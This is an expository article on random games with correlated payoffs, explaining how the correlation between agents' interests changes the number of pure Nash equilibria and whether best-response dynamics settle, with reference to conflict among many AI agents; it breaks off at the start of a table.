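# What random games with correlated payoffs predict about conflict among many AI agents

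## Games, equilibria and what counts as conflict

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Most game theorists analyze one game at a time, such as an auction or a price war between two shops. Researchers study random games to learn what games are like in general. They draw the payoffs at random, hold them fixed, and work out how often the resulting game has a stable outcome and how often agents who adjust to one another find it. The answers depend heavily on whether the payoffs are drawn so that the agents' interests tend to agree or to clash. Random games are relevant to AI because AI agents increasingly act alongside one another for different people, with objectives that overlap only partly, and nobody has written down the game they are playing.

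### Two small games

A game in normal form consists of n agents, a finite set of actions for each agent, and a payoff function uᵢ for each agent i. An action profile a specifies one action for every agent. It determines the outcome, and uᵢ(a) is the value of that outcome to agent i. If every agent has K actions, there are Kⁿ profiles and n·Kⁿ payoffs. With two actions per agent, a two-agent game has 8 payoffs and a ten-agent game has 10,240.

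An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff if the other agents keep their actions fixed. A pure Nash equilibrium is an action profile in which every agent is best-responding, so no agent can gain by changing its own action alone. A pure ε-equilibrium is a looser notion in which no agent can gain more than ε this way.

Matching pennies is the standard example of a game without a pure equilibrium. Two agents, Row and Column, each show one side of a coin. Row wins if the sides match and Column wins if they differ. In each cell, Row's payoff comes first.

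| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs add up to zero at every outcome, so this is a zero-sum game. Suppose both coins show heads and the agents take turns moving to their best action against the other's current one, a process called best-response dynamics. Column gains 2 by switching to tails, Row gains 2 by following, Column gains 2 by going back to heads, and Row follows again, so after four moves the pair is back where it began. A set of profiles that the dynamics enters and then goes round for ever is called a cycle or trap. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022) note in *Best-Response Dynamics in Two-Person Random Games with Correlated Payoffs* that a trap in a two-agent game without tied payoffs always contains an even number of profiles and at least four, so the trap in matching pennies is the smallest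 possible. At every profile one agent can gain 2 by switching. The game therefore has no pure ε-equilibrium for any ε below 2, as Pradelski and Tarbush (2025) note in *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria*. At ε = 2, every profile is a pure ε-equilibrium.

Now let the same two agents choose between two technical standards, A and B, that are useful only if both adopt the same one.

| | Column: A | Column: B |
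|---|---|---|
| Row: A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row: B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both agents receive the same payoff at every outcome, so this is a common-interest game. It has two pure equilibria, one twice as good as the other for both agents. If Row starts on A and Column on B, the order of moves determines which equilibrium they reach. If Column moves first, it switches to A and both get 2. If Row moves first, it switches to B and both get 1. Neither agent then wants to leave this worse equilibrium, because switching to A alone would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0.

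### Why potential games settle

The coordination game settles because each move that helps the mover also raises a quantity the two agents share. The same reasoning covers a much wider class. A potential game is one with a single function Ψ on action profiles such that, whenever one agent changes its action and the others do not, the change in that agent's payoff equals the change in Ψ:

uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Ψ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Ψ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

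where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone except i. In a common-interest game Ψ is simply the common payoff.

Every potential game has a pure equilibrium. There are finitely many profiles, so Ψ is highest at one of them. No agent can raise Ψ from there by changing its own action, and the agent's gain from such a change equals the change in Ψ, so no agent can gain.

Best-response dynamics must also end at a pure equilibrium, wherever they start. Each move strictly raises the mover's payoff and therefore Ψ, so the process can never return to a profile it has left. There are only Kⁿ profiles, so it must eventually reach one where no agent can gain by moving. Ψ need not be highest there; standard B is a stopping point too. The changes in any function around a closed loop add up to zero, but the four gains around the cycle in matching pennies add up to 8, so that game has no potential.

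An increase in the potential Ψ can leave every agent worse off. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gives an example of what later became known as the prisoner's dilemma. Both agents get 1 if both play their first action and −1 if both play their second. If they differ, the one on its second action gets 10 and the other gets −10. Whatever the other does, an agent gains 9 by switching from its first action to its second, so 9 times the number of agents on their second action serves as a potential. If both start on their first action, best-response dynamics switches them one after the other, which raises Ψ from 0 to 18 and lowers both payoffs from 1 to −1. Mimun and colleagues note that a potential game has the same pure equilibria as a common-interest game in which every agent's payoff is Ψ, but the agents' payoffs at those equilibria can differ between the two games.

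### Why researchers count pure equilibria

Agents can also randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of an agent's actions, and a mixed Nash equilibrium is a set of these strategies, one per agent, from which no agent can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is for each agent to play heads and tails with equal probability. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if agents may mix. Nash's 1951 paper gives a more direct proof, using a rule that shifts each agent's probabilities towards actions that would do better than its current mixture. The rule maps the space of mixed strategies continuously into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of strategies unchanged. In that set, no agent has an action that does better than its mixture,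 so the strategies form an equilibrium.

Every finite game has an equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed, so the existence of an equilibrium distinguishes between games only when strategies must be pure. Mixed equilibria also may not describe what agents do. Pradelski and Tarbush remark that mixed strategies "may lack foundations in some settings", and Mimun and colleagues say in the slides of a 2022 talk that they study pure equilibria because these have firmer foundations.

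An agent in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent between the actions it mixes, so it has no reason to play them with the required probabilities, which depend on the other side's payoffs. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six current language models on this point in a version of matching pennies. If one of Row's prizes rises and Column's prizes stay the same, Row should still play each action half the time, because that keeps Column indifferent. When that prize was eight times the base amount and the models reasoned before answering, they chose the action carrying it in 95 to 99.7% of replies. Human subjects in an earlier experiment chose it 96% of the time.

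Models also have trouble carrying out a mixed strategy when they know the right probabilities. When Foster told the models which probabilities to use, they missed by 15 to 19 percentage points on average, mostly because they picked the likelier action nearly every time. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, likewise found models that worked out the right strategy and then did not follow it. A random-number tool cut the errors in Foster's test to between 1 and 3 points, so an AI agent that has such a tool and uses it can randomise precisely. In the game itself, however, some models rarely used the tool. Even with it available, an opponent who knew a model's habits could earn roughly 4 to 14% more than its own equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Foster found no reliable gain against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

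In a well-known defence of mixed equilibria, the economist John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that if each agent's payoffs vary slightly in ways the others cannot see, every agent can play a pure action and still look random from outside. This explains how agents can appear to mix without deliberately randomizing, but not how they would come to play each action in the right proportion, and results from learning theory are discouraging on that point. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) studies a large family of learning rules in which an agent keeps a running score for each action and gives more probability to actions with higher scores. Under these rules, play that starts near an equilibrium is sure to stay near it and converge to it only if the equilibrium is strict, meaning that each agent has a single best response. Strict equilibria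 are always pure. The core of the proof is that the rules preserve volume in the space of scores. A set of starting points can change shape but cannot shrink, so it cannot close in on an equilibrium where every action has positive probability. A longer argument covers equilibria that mix only some of the actions.

That result concerns one family of rules, and others do better. In simulations from *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2018), agents who best-responded to all of their opponent's past moves often converged to mixed equilibria. However, *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) reports that no known rule whose individual steps are feasible to compute reaches an equilibrium in every game from every start. An earlier theorem ruled out convergent rules altogether, but it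 relied on a game with special numerical coincidences and on a demanding definition of convergence. Without those coincidences, convergent rules do exist. Biggar and colleagues describe two families of them, but even a single step of these rules is intractable to compute. They conjecture that this holds for all such rules unless Nash equilibria are easy to compute in general. Convergence guarantees do exist for special classes of games, including potential games and two-player zero-sum games.

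This makes pure equilibria natural to count in random games. If the payoffs come from a continuous distribution, ties have probability zero, so every pure equilibrium is strict, and the kind of learning Flokas and colleagues studied can therefore settle there.

### Drawing a game at random

Some finite games have a pure equilibrium and some do not, and neither group is negligible. Mimun and colleagues therefore put a probability distribution on games and ask how likely a pure equilibrium is. With n agents and K actions each, a game is a list of n·Kⁿ payoffs, which in a random game are drawn at random. The idea of a random game goes back at least to 1957.

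Pangallo and colleagues cite Robert May's work on ecosystems as their model. In 1972 May imagined a community of S species, each of which would return to its normal numbers if left to itself. He then added random interactions between the species. Any given pair interacted with probability C, and the effects were as likely to be harmful as helpful, with a typical strength σ. He found that a large community is almost certainly stable if σ is below 1/√(SC) and almost certainly unstable if σ is above it. With a hundred species that all interact, the threshold is 0.1. Only the choice of interactions is random, and the community follows fixed laws after that. Similarly, the payoffs in a random game are drawn at random but stay fixed during play, so the agents have a definite game to learn.

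Real ecosystems often persist where May's random ones would collapse. Ecologists still used his model as a baseline and asked what real food webs have that random ones lack. Pangallo and colleagues propose random games as the same kind of baseline, which leaves open whether any real set of agents resembles a random game.

A property is "typical" if it holds with high probability under a stated way of drawing the payoffs, usually with a probability that approaches 1 as n or K grows. A typical property can still fail in some games of every size. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) gives an example. No simple adjustment rule reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one, but when there are many agents with few actions each, one simple rule does so in all but an exponentially small fraction of those games.

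A property that is typical of random games can fail in the particular game someone cares about. In Nash's dilemma, the correlation between the two agents' payoffs at the same outcome (ρ) is about −0.98 over the four outcomes, almost as low as the −1 of a zero-sum game. Yet the game has a potential and settles in two moves, because its gains match exactly, at 9 each. Independent draws from a continuous distribution produce such a match with probability zero. The choice of distribution therefore matters, and Mimun and colleagues concede that it is not clear which one would be natural.

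### Three meanings of conflict

People use "conflict" for quite different results of a game, and a finding about one may have little bearing on the others.

Conflict can mean that no stable outcome exists, as in matching pennies. A stable outcome here is a pure equilibrium, or a pure ε-equilibrium where some slack is realistic.

Conflict can also mean that a stable outcome exists but the agents do not reach it. Pangallo and colleagues work through a game with four actions per agent that has both a pure equilibrium and a cycle of four profiles. From one starting profile, play reaches the equilibrium in a single step if Column moves first, but enters the cycle and stays there if Row moves first. Whether the agents get stuck depends on both the game and how they adjust their actions, so a different learning rule may give a different result for the same payoffs.

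Or the agents may reach a stable outcome, in which their behaviour looks settled, even though another profile would have been better for them. Two agents on standard B are in this position, and so are the two in Nash's dilemma, who get −1 each when they could have got 1 each.

Agents can keep switching strategies without ending up worse off. During one lap of the cycle in matching pennies, each agent wins twice and loses twice, for an average of 0, the same as in the mixed equilibrium. By contrast, each agent loses 2 in Nash's dilemma, even though the outcome is stable.

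Opposed objectives are a separate matter. They are a property of the payoffs, and they don't by themselves determine how the players act. For example, matching pennies is still zero-sum if we change the payoffs to 3 for Row and −3 for Column when Row shows tails and Column shows heads. But tails is now better for Row whatever Column does, and Column's best reply is tails, so both players settle on tails.

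## How correlated payoffs are built into a random game

In the simplest random game, every payoff is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, so we can't infer an outcome's value to one agent from its value to another. To study agents who partly agree or partly clash, researchers draw the n payoffs at each action profile together, with a chosen correlation ρ between any two of them. Papers differ in how they produce this correlation and which parameters they use, but most of these parameters can be converted into one another.

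### A shared term in every payoff

Scarsini and Rinott (2000), in *On the number of pure strategy Nash equilibria in random games*, kept the draws at different profiles independent but let the payoffs within a profile depend on one another. As Mimun and colleagues describe the construction, each payoff is the sum of two normally distributed terms, one private to the agent and one common to all. If every payoff is to have variance 1, the sum can be written as

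uᵢ(a) = √(1−ρ) · zᵢ(a) + √ρ · z(a),

where the private terms zᵢ and the common term z are independent standard normal draws, made afresh at every profile a. Two agents' payoffs have only the common term in common. Its variance is ρ, so the correlation is ρ too. At ρ = 0 the payoffs are independent, and at ρ = 1 the game is a common-interest game.

Adding a common term can only make payoffs agree. For negative correlation one can draw all n payoffs at once from a joint normal distribution that treats every agent alike, which is how *Efficiency of equilibria in games with random payoffs* (2020) describes the model. Pradelski and Tarbush instead use one formula for both directions. Each agent i has a private value vᵢ(a) for each profile, drawn independently and uniformly between −1/2 and 1/2, and its payoff is

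uᵢ(a) = vᵢ(a) + (λ/n) Σⱼ vⱼ(a).

The second term is the common-term weight, λ, times the average of everyone's private values. Suppose three agents have private values of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2 at some profile, with an average of 0.1. At λ = 1 their payoffs are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. At λ = −1 they are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, which add up to zero. A bonus that depends on how far each salesperson beats the office average works like λ = −1. Changing λ doesn't affect the gaps between the agents' payoffs, only their total, which is the sum of the private values times 1 + λ.

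The correlation follows from a short calculation. If s² is the variance of a private value, then

Var(uᵢ) = s²(1 + (2λ + λ²)/n) and Cov(uᵢ, uⱼ) = s²(2λ + λ²)/n.

Since 2λ + λ² = (1+λ)² − 1, dividing the covariance by the variance gives

ρ = ((1+λ)² − 1) / (n + (1+λ)² − 1).

As λ rises from −1 without limit, ρ rises from −1/(n−1) towards 1 but never reaches it, so the formula leaves out exact common-interest games. Pradelski and Tarbush regard their model as equivalent to that of Scarsini and Rinott, apart from the shape of the distribution. The scale also differs, because the variance of a payoff under this formula is s²/(1−ρ), which doubles between ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.5. This does not affect pure Nash equilibria, which depend only on how each agent ranks its options, but it does affect pure ε-equilibria, because ε is an amount of payoff.

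Mimun and colleagues create correlation in two-agent games by drawing all payoffs independently and then copying some of them. At each profile, they replace the second agent's payoff with the first agent's with probability p. The correlation is perfect where they copy and zero elsewhere, and the second agent's payoff has the same distribution either way, so ρ = p. This method cannot produce negative correlation. At ρ = 0.5, it gives the agents identical payoffs at about half the profiles and unrelated payoffs at the rest, whereas a common normal term makes their payoffs partly shared at every profile, so two random games with the same ρ can have different joint distributions of payoffs.

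### How opposed a whole group can be

The lower limit of −1/(n−1) is not a quirk of one formula. It holds for any n agents whose payoffs all have the same pairwise correlation, as interchangeable agents' payoffs must. Kadane (2014), in *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables*, gives a proof of a few lines. Shift and rescale each agent's payoff at a profile so that it has mean 0 and variance 1, which leaves the correlations alone, and call the results Y₁, …, Yₙ. The variance of their sum consists of n variances, each equal to 1, and n(n−1) covariances, each equal to ρ. A variance cannot be negative, so

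0 ≤ Var(Y₁ + … + Yₙ) = n + n(n−1)ρ,

and therefore ρ ≥ −1/(n−1).

Two agents can be perfectly opposed (ρ = −1), but three cannot all be perfectly opposed to one another. If A and C both gain whenever B loses, then A and C gain together. The lowest correlation that every pair can share is −1/2 for three agents, −0.11 for ten, and about −0.001 for a thousand, so the agents in a large group cannot all be strongly opposed to one another. There is no similar limit on agreement, since any number of agents can have identical payoffs.

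When ρ is at its lower limit, −1/(n−1), the variance of the sum is zero, so the total payoff is the same at every outcome. If payoffs are centred on zero, the game is zero-sum. *Likelihood Geometry of Correlation Models* (2020) states the same limit in terms of matrices. A correlation matrix whose off-diagonal entries all equal ρ is positive definite only if ρ lies strictly between −1/(n−1) and 1. Zero-sum games are at the lower end of that range and common-interest games are at the upper end.

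In a zero-sum game with a thousand agents, an agent can be completely opposed to the rest of the group taken together while having almost no conflict with any one member. Two agents' payoffs may have a correlation of only −0.001, but each agent's payoff is exactly minus the sum of the other 999, so its correlation with that sum is −1. If an outcome gives one agent a unit more than usual, the others together get a unit less, or about a thousandth each.

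The limit also makes any fixed negative correlation impossible once the group is large enough. A common correlation of −0.05, for example, is possible for at most 21 agents. Studying competition in ever larger groups therefore requires either letting ρ approach zero or dropping the assumption that every pair has the same correlation.

### Converting between the parameters

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, build the shrinking into their parameter. They draw payoffs from a joint normal distribution with

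ρ = Γ/(n−1),

where the competition parameter Γ runs from −1, a zero-sum game, through 0, independence, to n−1, a common-interest game. Since Γ is (n−1)ρ, it is also the covariance between one agent's payoff and the sum of all the others', when each payoff has variance 1. If an agent's payoff is one unit above average, the others' payoffs together are Γ units above average in expectation. One sentence in the paper calls Γ the correlation itself, which is true only for two agents.

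Sanders and colleagues chose this distribution because it is the only joint normal distribution that treats all agents and all actions alike and makes payoffs at different profiles uncorrelated. Scarsini and Rinott's normal model meets the same conditions, so it is the same model with different labels. Pradelski and Tarbush's formula also produces this model if the private values are normal rather than uniform.

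To convert between ρ and λ, note that the formula for ρ implies 1 − ρ = n/(n + (1+λ)² − 1). Dividing ρ by this and multiplying by n gives

nρ/(1−ρ) = (1+λ)² − 1.

When λ stays fixed and n is large, ρ is small and Γ is close to (1+λ)² − 1. The table fixes λ in its first four rows and ρ in its last two.

| Held fixed | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = −1 (zero-sum) | ρ = −1, Γ = −1 | ρ = −0.111, Γ = −1 | ρ = −0.0010, Γ = −1 |
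| λ = −0.5 | ρ = −0.6, Γ = −0.6 | ρ = −0.081, Γ = −0.73 | ρ = −0.00075, Γ = −0.75 |
| λ = 0 (independent) | ρ = 0, Γ = 0 | ρ = 0, Γ = 0 | ρ = 0, Γ = 0 |
| λ = 1 | ρ = 0.6, Γ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.231, Γ = 2.08 | ρ = 0.0030, Γ = 2.99 |
| ρ = 0.1 | λ = 0.11, Γ = 0.1 | λ = 0.45, Γ = 0.9 | λ = 9.59, Γ = 99.9 |
| ρ = 0.5 | λ = 0.73, Γ = 0.5 | λ = 2.32, Γ = 4.5 | λ = 30.6, Γ = 499.5 |

If λ is fixed, ρ falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, whereas keeping ρ at a fixed positive value requires λ to grow like √n and Γ like n. A theorem about "positively correlated payoffs" in large games may therefore concern a correlation of 0.5 or one of 0.003, depending on which parameter is held constant. Both cases matter, since the theorems on pure equilibria show large effects even for the smaller correlations.

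### Games played in pairs

All the recipes so far need a payoff for every agent at every profile. For ten agents with ten actions each, as Sanders and colleagues point out, that is a hundred billion random numbers. A more economical approach builds a large game out of interactions between pairs. Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2023), in *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions*, give each agent two actions, written Sᵢ = +1 and Sᵢ = −1, and the payoff

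uᵢ = Sᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ Sⱼ.

The coefficient Jᵢⱼ measures how agent j's action affects agent i's payoff. Agent i does better by matching j's action if the coefficient is positive, and by doing the opposite if it is negative. The coefficients are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of agents. This scaling keeps payoffs from growing as agents join. A game with ten agents has 90 coefficients, and one with a thousand has 999,000.

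The tuning parameter in these games is the reciprocity η, the correlation between Jᵢⱼ and Jⱼᵢ. At η = 1, Jᵢⱼ and Jⱼᵢ are equal, so both agents in a pair want the same thing, either to match or to differ. At η = −1 they are opposite, so one agent wants to match and the other wants to differ, as in matching pennies. At η = 0 they are unrelated. Garnier-Brun and colleagues set η through an asymmetry parameter ε, with ε = 0, 1 and 2 corresponding to η = 1, 0 and −1. This ε is unrelated to the ε of approximate equilibrium.

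How correlated are two agents' payoffs at a given profile? Leave out any effect of an agent on itself and let s² now be the variance of a coefficient. Agent i's payoff is a sum of n−1 independent terms, so its variance is (n−1)s². The payoffs of agents i and k are related only through the link between the two of them, which contributes SᵢJᵢₖSₖ to one and SₖJₖᵢSᵢ to the other. The actions cancel in the product because each squares to 1. That leaves JᵢₖJₖᵢ, whose average is ηs². Hence

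ρ = ηs² / ((n−1)s²) = η/(n−1),

or about η/n. The correlation is small because two agents share one link out of the n−1 that make up each payoff.

At any single profile, (n−1)ρ therefore equals the reciprocity η, which makes reciprocity the counterpart of Γ. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game* (Chan and Galla, 2026) uses the letter Γ for reciprocity. But reciprocity cannot exceed 1, while Γ can go up to n−1, so pairwise games of this kind cover the whole competitive range but only a small part of the cooperative range. With a thousand agents, the highest payoff correlation they allow is 0.001.

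At η = 1, a pairwise game is an exact potential game. When agent i switches, its payoff changes by −2SᵢΣⱼJᵢⱼSⱼ. Because Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ, the sum of JᵢⱼSᵢSⱼ over all pairs changes by the same amount. Best-response dynamics must therefore end at a pure equilibrium, even though the payoffs are nearly uncorrelated. A thousand-agent game that gets the same ρ of 0.001 from a common term is a potential game with probability zero.

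Chan and Galla's construction shows another way that ρ can change while incentives stay the same. They start from a separate two-by-two payoff table for each agent in each pair and find that learning depends only on what an agent gains by changing its own action. So one could add to an agent's payoffs any amount that depends only on the other agents' actions, which could raise or lower ρ without changing any best response. The value η/(n−1) holds for the game without these additions.

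### Correlation across action profiles

Payoffs can be correlated across agents or across profiles. ρ measures only the correlation between different agents' payoffs at the same profile. The correlation between one agent's payoffs at different profiles is zero in the recipes based on a common term, on copying or on Γ. In those games, if one agent out of a thousand changes its action, all thousand receive payoffs unrelated to the ones they had before.

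In a pairwise game, by contrast, if agent j switches, only one of the n−1 terms in agent i's payoff changes sign, so the correlation between i's old and new payoffs is (n−3)/(n−1), or 0.998 for a thousand agents. If i itself switches, its payoff reverses exactly, so the correlation is −1. This regularity allows a perfectly reciprocal pairwise game to have a potential at such a low ρ.

Payoffs can also be correlated across profiles but not across agents. Daskalakis, Dimakis and Mossel (2011), in *Connectivity and Equilibrium in Random Games*, place the agents on a network and give each a random payoff table. In such a graphical game, an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours. If there are ten agents with two actions and two neighbours each, an agent's table has 8 entries, and each entry sets the agent's payoff at 128 of the 1,024 profiles. In Pradelski and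 Tarbush's version, the entries are independent between agents, so ρ is zero however sparse the network is.

Both kinds of correlation seem likely for real agents. Most changes in one agent's behaviour barely affect most other agents' situations, and a model that redraws every payoff after every move cannot represent that. The payoffs are redrawn to keep the mathematics manageable.

### What interchangeable agents leave out

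These recipes use one value of ρ for every pair of agents. In reality, each of the 499,500 pairs in a population of a thousand could have its own correlation. The argument for the lower limit still applies to the average over all pairs, but an average of about −0.001 is consistent with either a diffuse zero-sum contest or two rival blocs, and a recipe with a single ρ produces only the diffuse contest.

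Pairwise games allow somewhat more variety, because once the coefficients are drawn, some pairs have compatible aims and others clash. But the draws for different pairs are independent, so two agents who are both compatible with a third are no more likely than any other two to be compatible with each other. Stable alliances therefore form only by chance. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also let every agent interact with every other, though they say sparser links would probably be more realistic for an economy.

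The actions are also interchangeable before the payoffs are drawn, except in games with extra structure, so no action is the aggressive or the cooperative one. The prisoner's dilemma depends on such a difference between its two actions. Chan and Galla introduce a partial version of this difference by giving each agent a random bias towards one of its two actions, but the biases vary from agent to agent, so no action is tempting for everybody at once.

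## How correlation changes the number of pure equilibria

A random game with independent payoffs has one pure equilibrium on average, whatever its size. This average grows exponentially with the number of agents if their payoffs have even a slight positive correlation, and shrinks towards zero if the correlation is slightly negative.

### Independent payoffs

An agent is best-responding at a given action profile if its payoff there beats the K−1 payoffs it could get by switching. Each of the K draws is equally likely to be the highest, so this happens with probability 1/K. The agents' payoffs are independent, so all n agents are best-responding with probability K⁻ⁿ. There are Kⁿ profiles, so the expected number of pure equilibria is

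Kⁿ · K⁻ⁿ = 1.

Some games have no pure equilibrium, even though the average is one. With two agents and two actions each, every agent has a preferred reply to each of the other's actions, which gives sixteen equally likely patterns. Two are cycles with no equilibrium, like matching pennies, two have a pair of equilibria, like the choice between standards, and the other twelve have exactly one. The probability of at least one equilibrium is therefore 7/8.

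The calculation extends to two agents with any number of actions. If we write the game as a table, two equilibria can't share a row or a column, because one agent would then have two best replies to the same action. Cells that share neither depend on separate payoffs, so they are independent. Counting the ways to place j equilibria gives

P(no pure equilibrium) = Σⱼ (−1)ʲ C(K, j)² j! / K²ʲ, with j running from 0 to K,

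where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j actions out of K. The probability of at least one equilibrium is 0.79 with three actions and 0.67 with ten. It keeps falling towards 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

In the same limit, the number of equilibria follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. This distribution describes how many of a very large number of unlikely, nearly independent events occur, and here each event is a profile being an equilibrium. The probability of k equilibria is 1/(e·k!), so about 37% of large games have none, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have more. The events are only nearly independent because two profiles that differ in a single agent's action can't both be equilibria.

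According to the history in *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues, 2019), Goldberg, Goldman and Newman proved in 1968 that the probability of at least one pure equilibrium in a two-agent game tends to 1 − 1/e as the number of actions grows. Dresher extended this to any fixed number of agents in 1970. *Limiting Distributions of the Number of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria* (Powers, 1990) showed that the number of pure equilibria tends to a Poisson distribution with mean 1 when at least two agents' numbers of actions go to infinity. Stanford derived the exact distribution for finite games in 1995. Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon had by then shown that the limit is also Poisson with mean 1 when each agent keeps a fixed number of actions and the number of agents grows.

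### Identical payoffs

In a common-interest game, a profile is an equilibrium if the shared payoff there beats the shared payoff at every profile one agent could reach by switching. There are n(K−1) of these, since each of the n agents has K−1 alternatives. The highest of the n(K−1)+1 draws is equally likely to be any of them, so the expected number of equilibria is

Kⁿ / (n(K−1) + 1).

In a common-interest game, ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 profiles, and each profile is an equilibrium with probability 1/11, so the expected number of equilibria is about 93. With independent payoffs, the probability for each profile would be only 1/1,024, because ten separate draws must all be high enough that no agent gains by switching actions. In the common-interest game, one high draw is enough because all ten agents receive the same payoff.

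### Two agents, from agreement to opposition

Mimun and colleagues give an exact formula for the cases in between, using their construction in which the second agent's payoff copies the first's with probability p. If the payoff at a profile is a copy, that one number has to beat K−1 alternatives for each agent, 2K−2 in all, which happens with probability 1/(2K−1). If it is not a copy, the probability is 1/K², as before. Adding the two cases over K² profiles gives

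E = pK²/(2K−1) + (1 − p).

| Expected pure equilibria | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 10 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| K = 100 | 1 | 5.9 | 25.6 | 50.3 |
| K = 1,000 | 1 | 50.9 | 250.6 | 500.3 |

For large K, the number of pure equilibria is close to pK/2. Mimun and colleagues prove that this holds for nearly every game drawn, not only on average. It also holds if p shrinks as K grows, as long as p shrinks more slowly than 1/K. Two agents with very many actions can therefore have many equilibria even if they agree at only a small share of profiles.

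The way the correlation arises matters, though. When payoffs are normally distributed, Berg and Weigt, in *Entropy and typical properties of Nash equilibria in two-player games*, find that the expected number of pure equilibria grows roughly like

K^(2ρ/(1+ρ)).

The exponent comes from the probability that both agents' payoffs are high at the same profile. The best of K standard normal draws is about √(2 ln K), and two payoffs with correlation ρ both exceed that level with probability roughly K^(−2/(1+ρ)). Multiplying this probability by the K² profiles gives the formula. At ρ = 1 the count grows in proportion to K, as it does with copying, but at ρ = 0.1 it grows only like K^0.18. With a thousand actions and ρ = 0.1, the exact expectation for normal payoffs is about 2.6, against 51 for copying. Copying produces more equilibria because it makes the payoffs identical at a tenth of the profiles,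 including some of the best ones, while a weak normal correlation only slightly raises one agent's payoff, on average, where the other's is high.

For negative ρ the exponent is negative, so pure equilibria become rare as K grows. They are rarest in zero-sum games. There, a pure equilibrium is a saddle point, an entry in Row's payoff table that is the highest in its column and the lowest in its row. These conditions involve 2K−1 numbers. Of their (2K−1)! possible orders, ((K−1)!)² put the entry above everything else in its column and below everything else in its row. A table without ties has at most one saddle point, so the expected number is also the probability that one exists:

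K² · ((K−1)!)² / (2K−1)! = (K!)² / (2K−1)!.

The probability that a random two-player zero-sum game has a pure equilibrium is 2/3 when each player has two actions, 0.3 with three and about 0.0001 with ten. The result goes back to a 1957 note by A. J. Goldman. Amiet and colleagues report that he showed the probability goes to zero as the number of actions grows.

### Three regimes

Scarsini and Rinott proved that the sign of the correlation decides the outcome in large games generally. Their normal model has three regimes:

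- If ρ is negative, the probability that the game has any pure equilibrium tends to 0.
- If ρ is zero, the number of pure equilibria tends to a Poisson distribution with mean 1.
- If ρ is positive, the number grows without limit, and its fluctuations around its mean approach a normal distribution.

They took two limits, which allow different fixed values of ρ. In the first, the number of agents stays fixed while the number of actions grows, so ρ can be any fixed value that the group size allows. In the second, the number of actions stays fixed while the number of agents, n, grows. ρ can still be fixed at a positive value, but not at a negative one, because its lower limit of −1/(n−1) approaches zero. Pradelski and Tarbush explain that the result for negative ρ in this second limit concerns zero-sum games, where ρ equals that lower limit.

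This leaves a wide gap for large groups. Among a thousand agents, a fixed correlation ρ of 0.1 is a strong common interest, with a common-term weight λ of nearly 10. The gap includes weaker common interests, such as a λ of 1 or 0.1, where ρ is a few thousandths or less.

### Why a correlation of order 1/n is enough

Pradelski and Tarbush close most of this gap. They prove that the probability of a pure equilibrium tends to 1 as n grows, provided that the number of actions per agent stays below a fixed limit and λ stays above a positive constant. Under the same conditions, the number of equilibria, measured in standard deviations from its mean, approaches a normal distribution. When λ is constant, ρ shrinks like 1/n, so a correlation of order 1/n is enough. The theorem also allows λ to grow at any rate, so it covers the fixed positive correlations that Scarsini and Rinott studied.

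Such a weak correlation can have such a large effect because each agent's payoff at an equilibrium is the best of K, so the agents' private values there tend to be high. With two actions and private values between −1/2 and 1/2, the better of two independent draws averages 1/6. The average private value across a large group is therefore well above zero at an equilibrium, and the common term raises everyone's payoff accordingly. If one agent switches, all the private values are drawn afresh, so their average is almost certainly close to zero and the common term adds almost nothing. This gives every agent an extra incentive not to switch.

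Pradelski and Tarbush show that a head start of s, where s is at most 1, multiplies each agent's chance of best-responding by at least 1 + s. Over n agents, these factors multiply to at least (1 + s)ⁿ. The expected number of equilibria would be 1 without the head start, so even a small head start makes the expected number grow exponentially with n.

The proof gives a growth rate far below the real one because it uses constants chosen to keep the argument simple. For two actions and λ = 1, the guaranteed minimum grows by about 0.3% with each added agent, so it takes about 240 more agents to double. This minimum holds only once n is large enough.

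With two actions and normal payoffs, one can calculate the expected number exactly. An agent is best-responding if its payoff at the profile minus its payoff after switching is positive. Any two agents' differences have correlation ρ/2, because each difference has variance 2 and the two have only the original profile in common. The expected number of equilibria is therefore 2ⁿ times the probability that n normal variables with pairwise correlation ρ/2 are all positive. For ρ ≥ 0 this equals

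2ⁿ ∫ φ(z) Φ(z√(ρ/(2−ρ)))ⁿ dz,

where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of a standard normal variable. At ρ = 0 the formula gives 1, and at ρ = 1 it gives 2ⁿ/(n+1), the common-interest count for two actions.

| Expected pure equilibria, K = 2 | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
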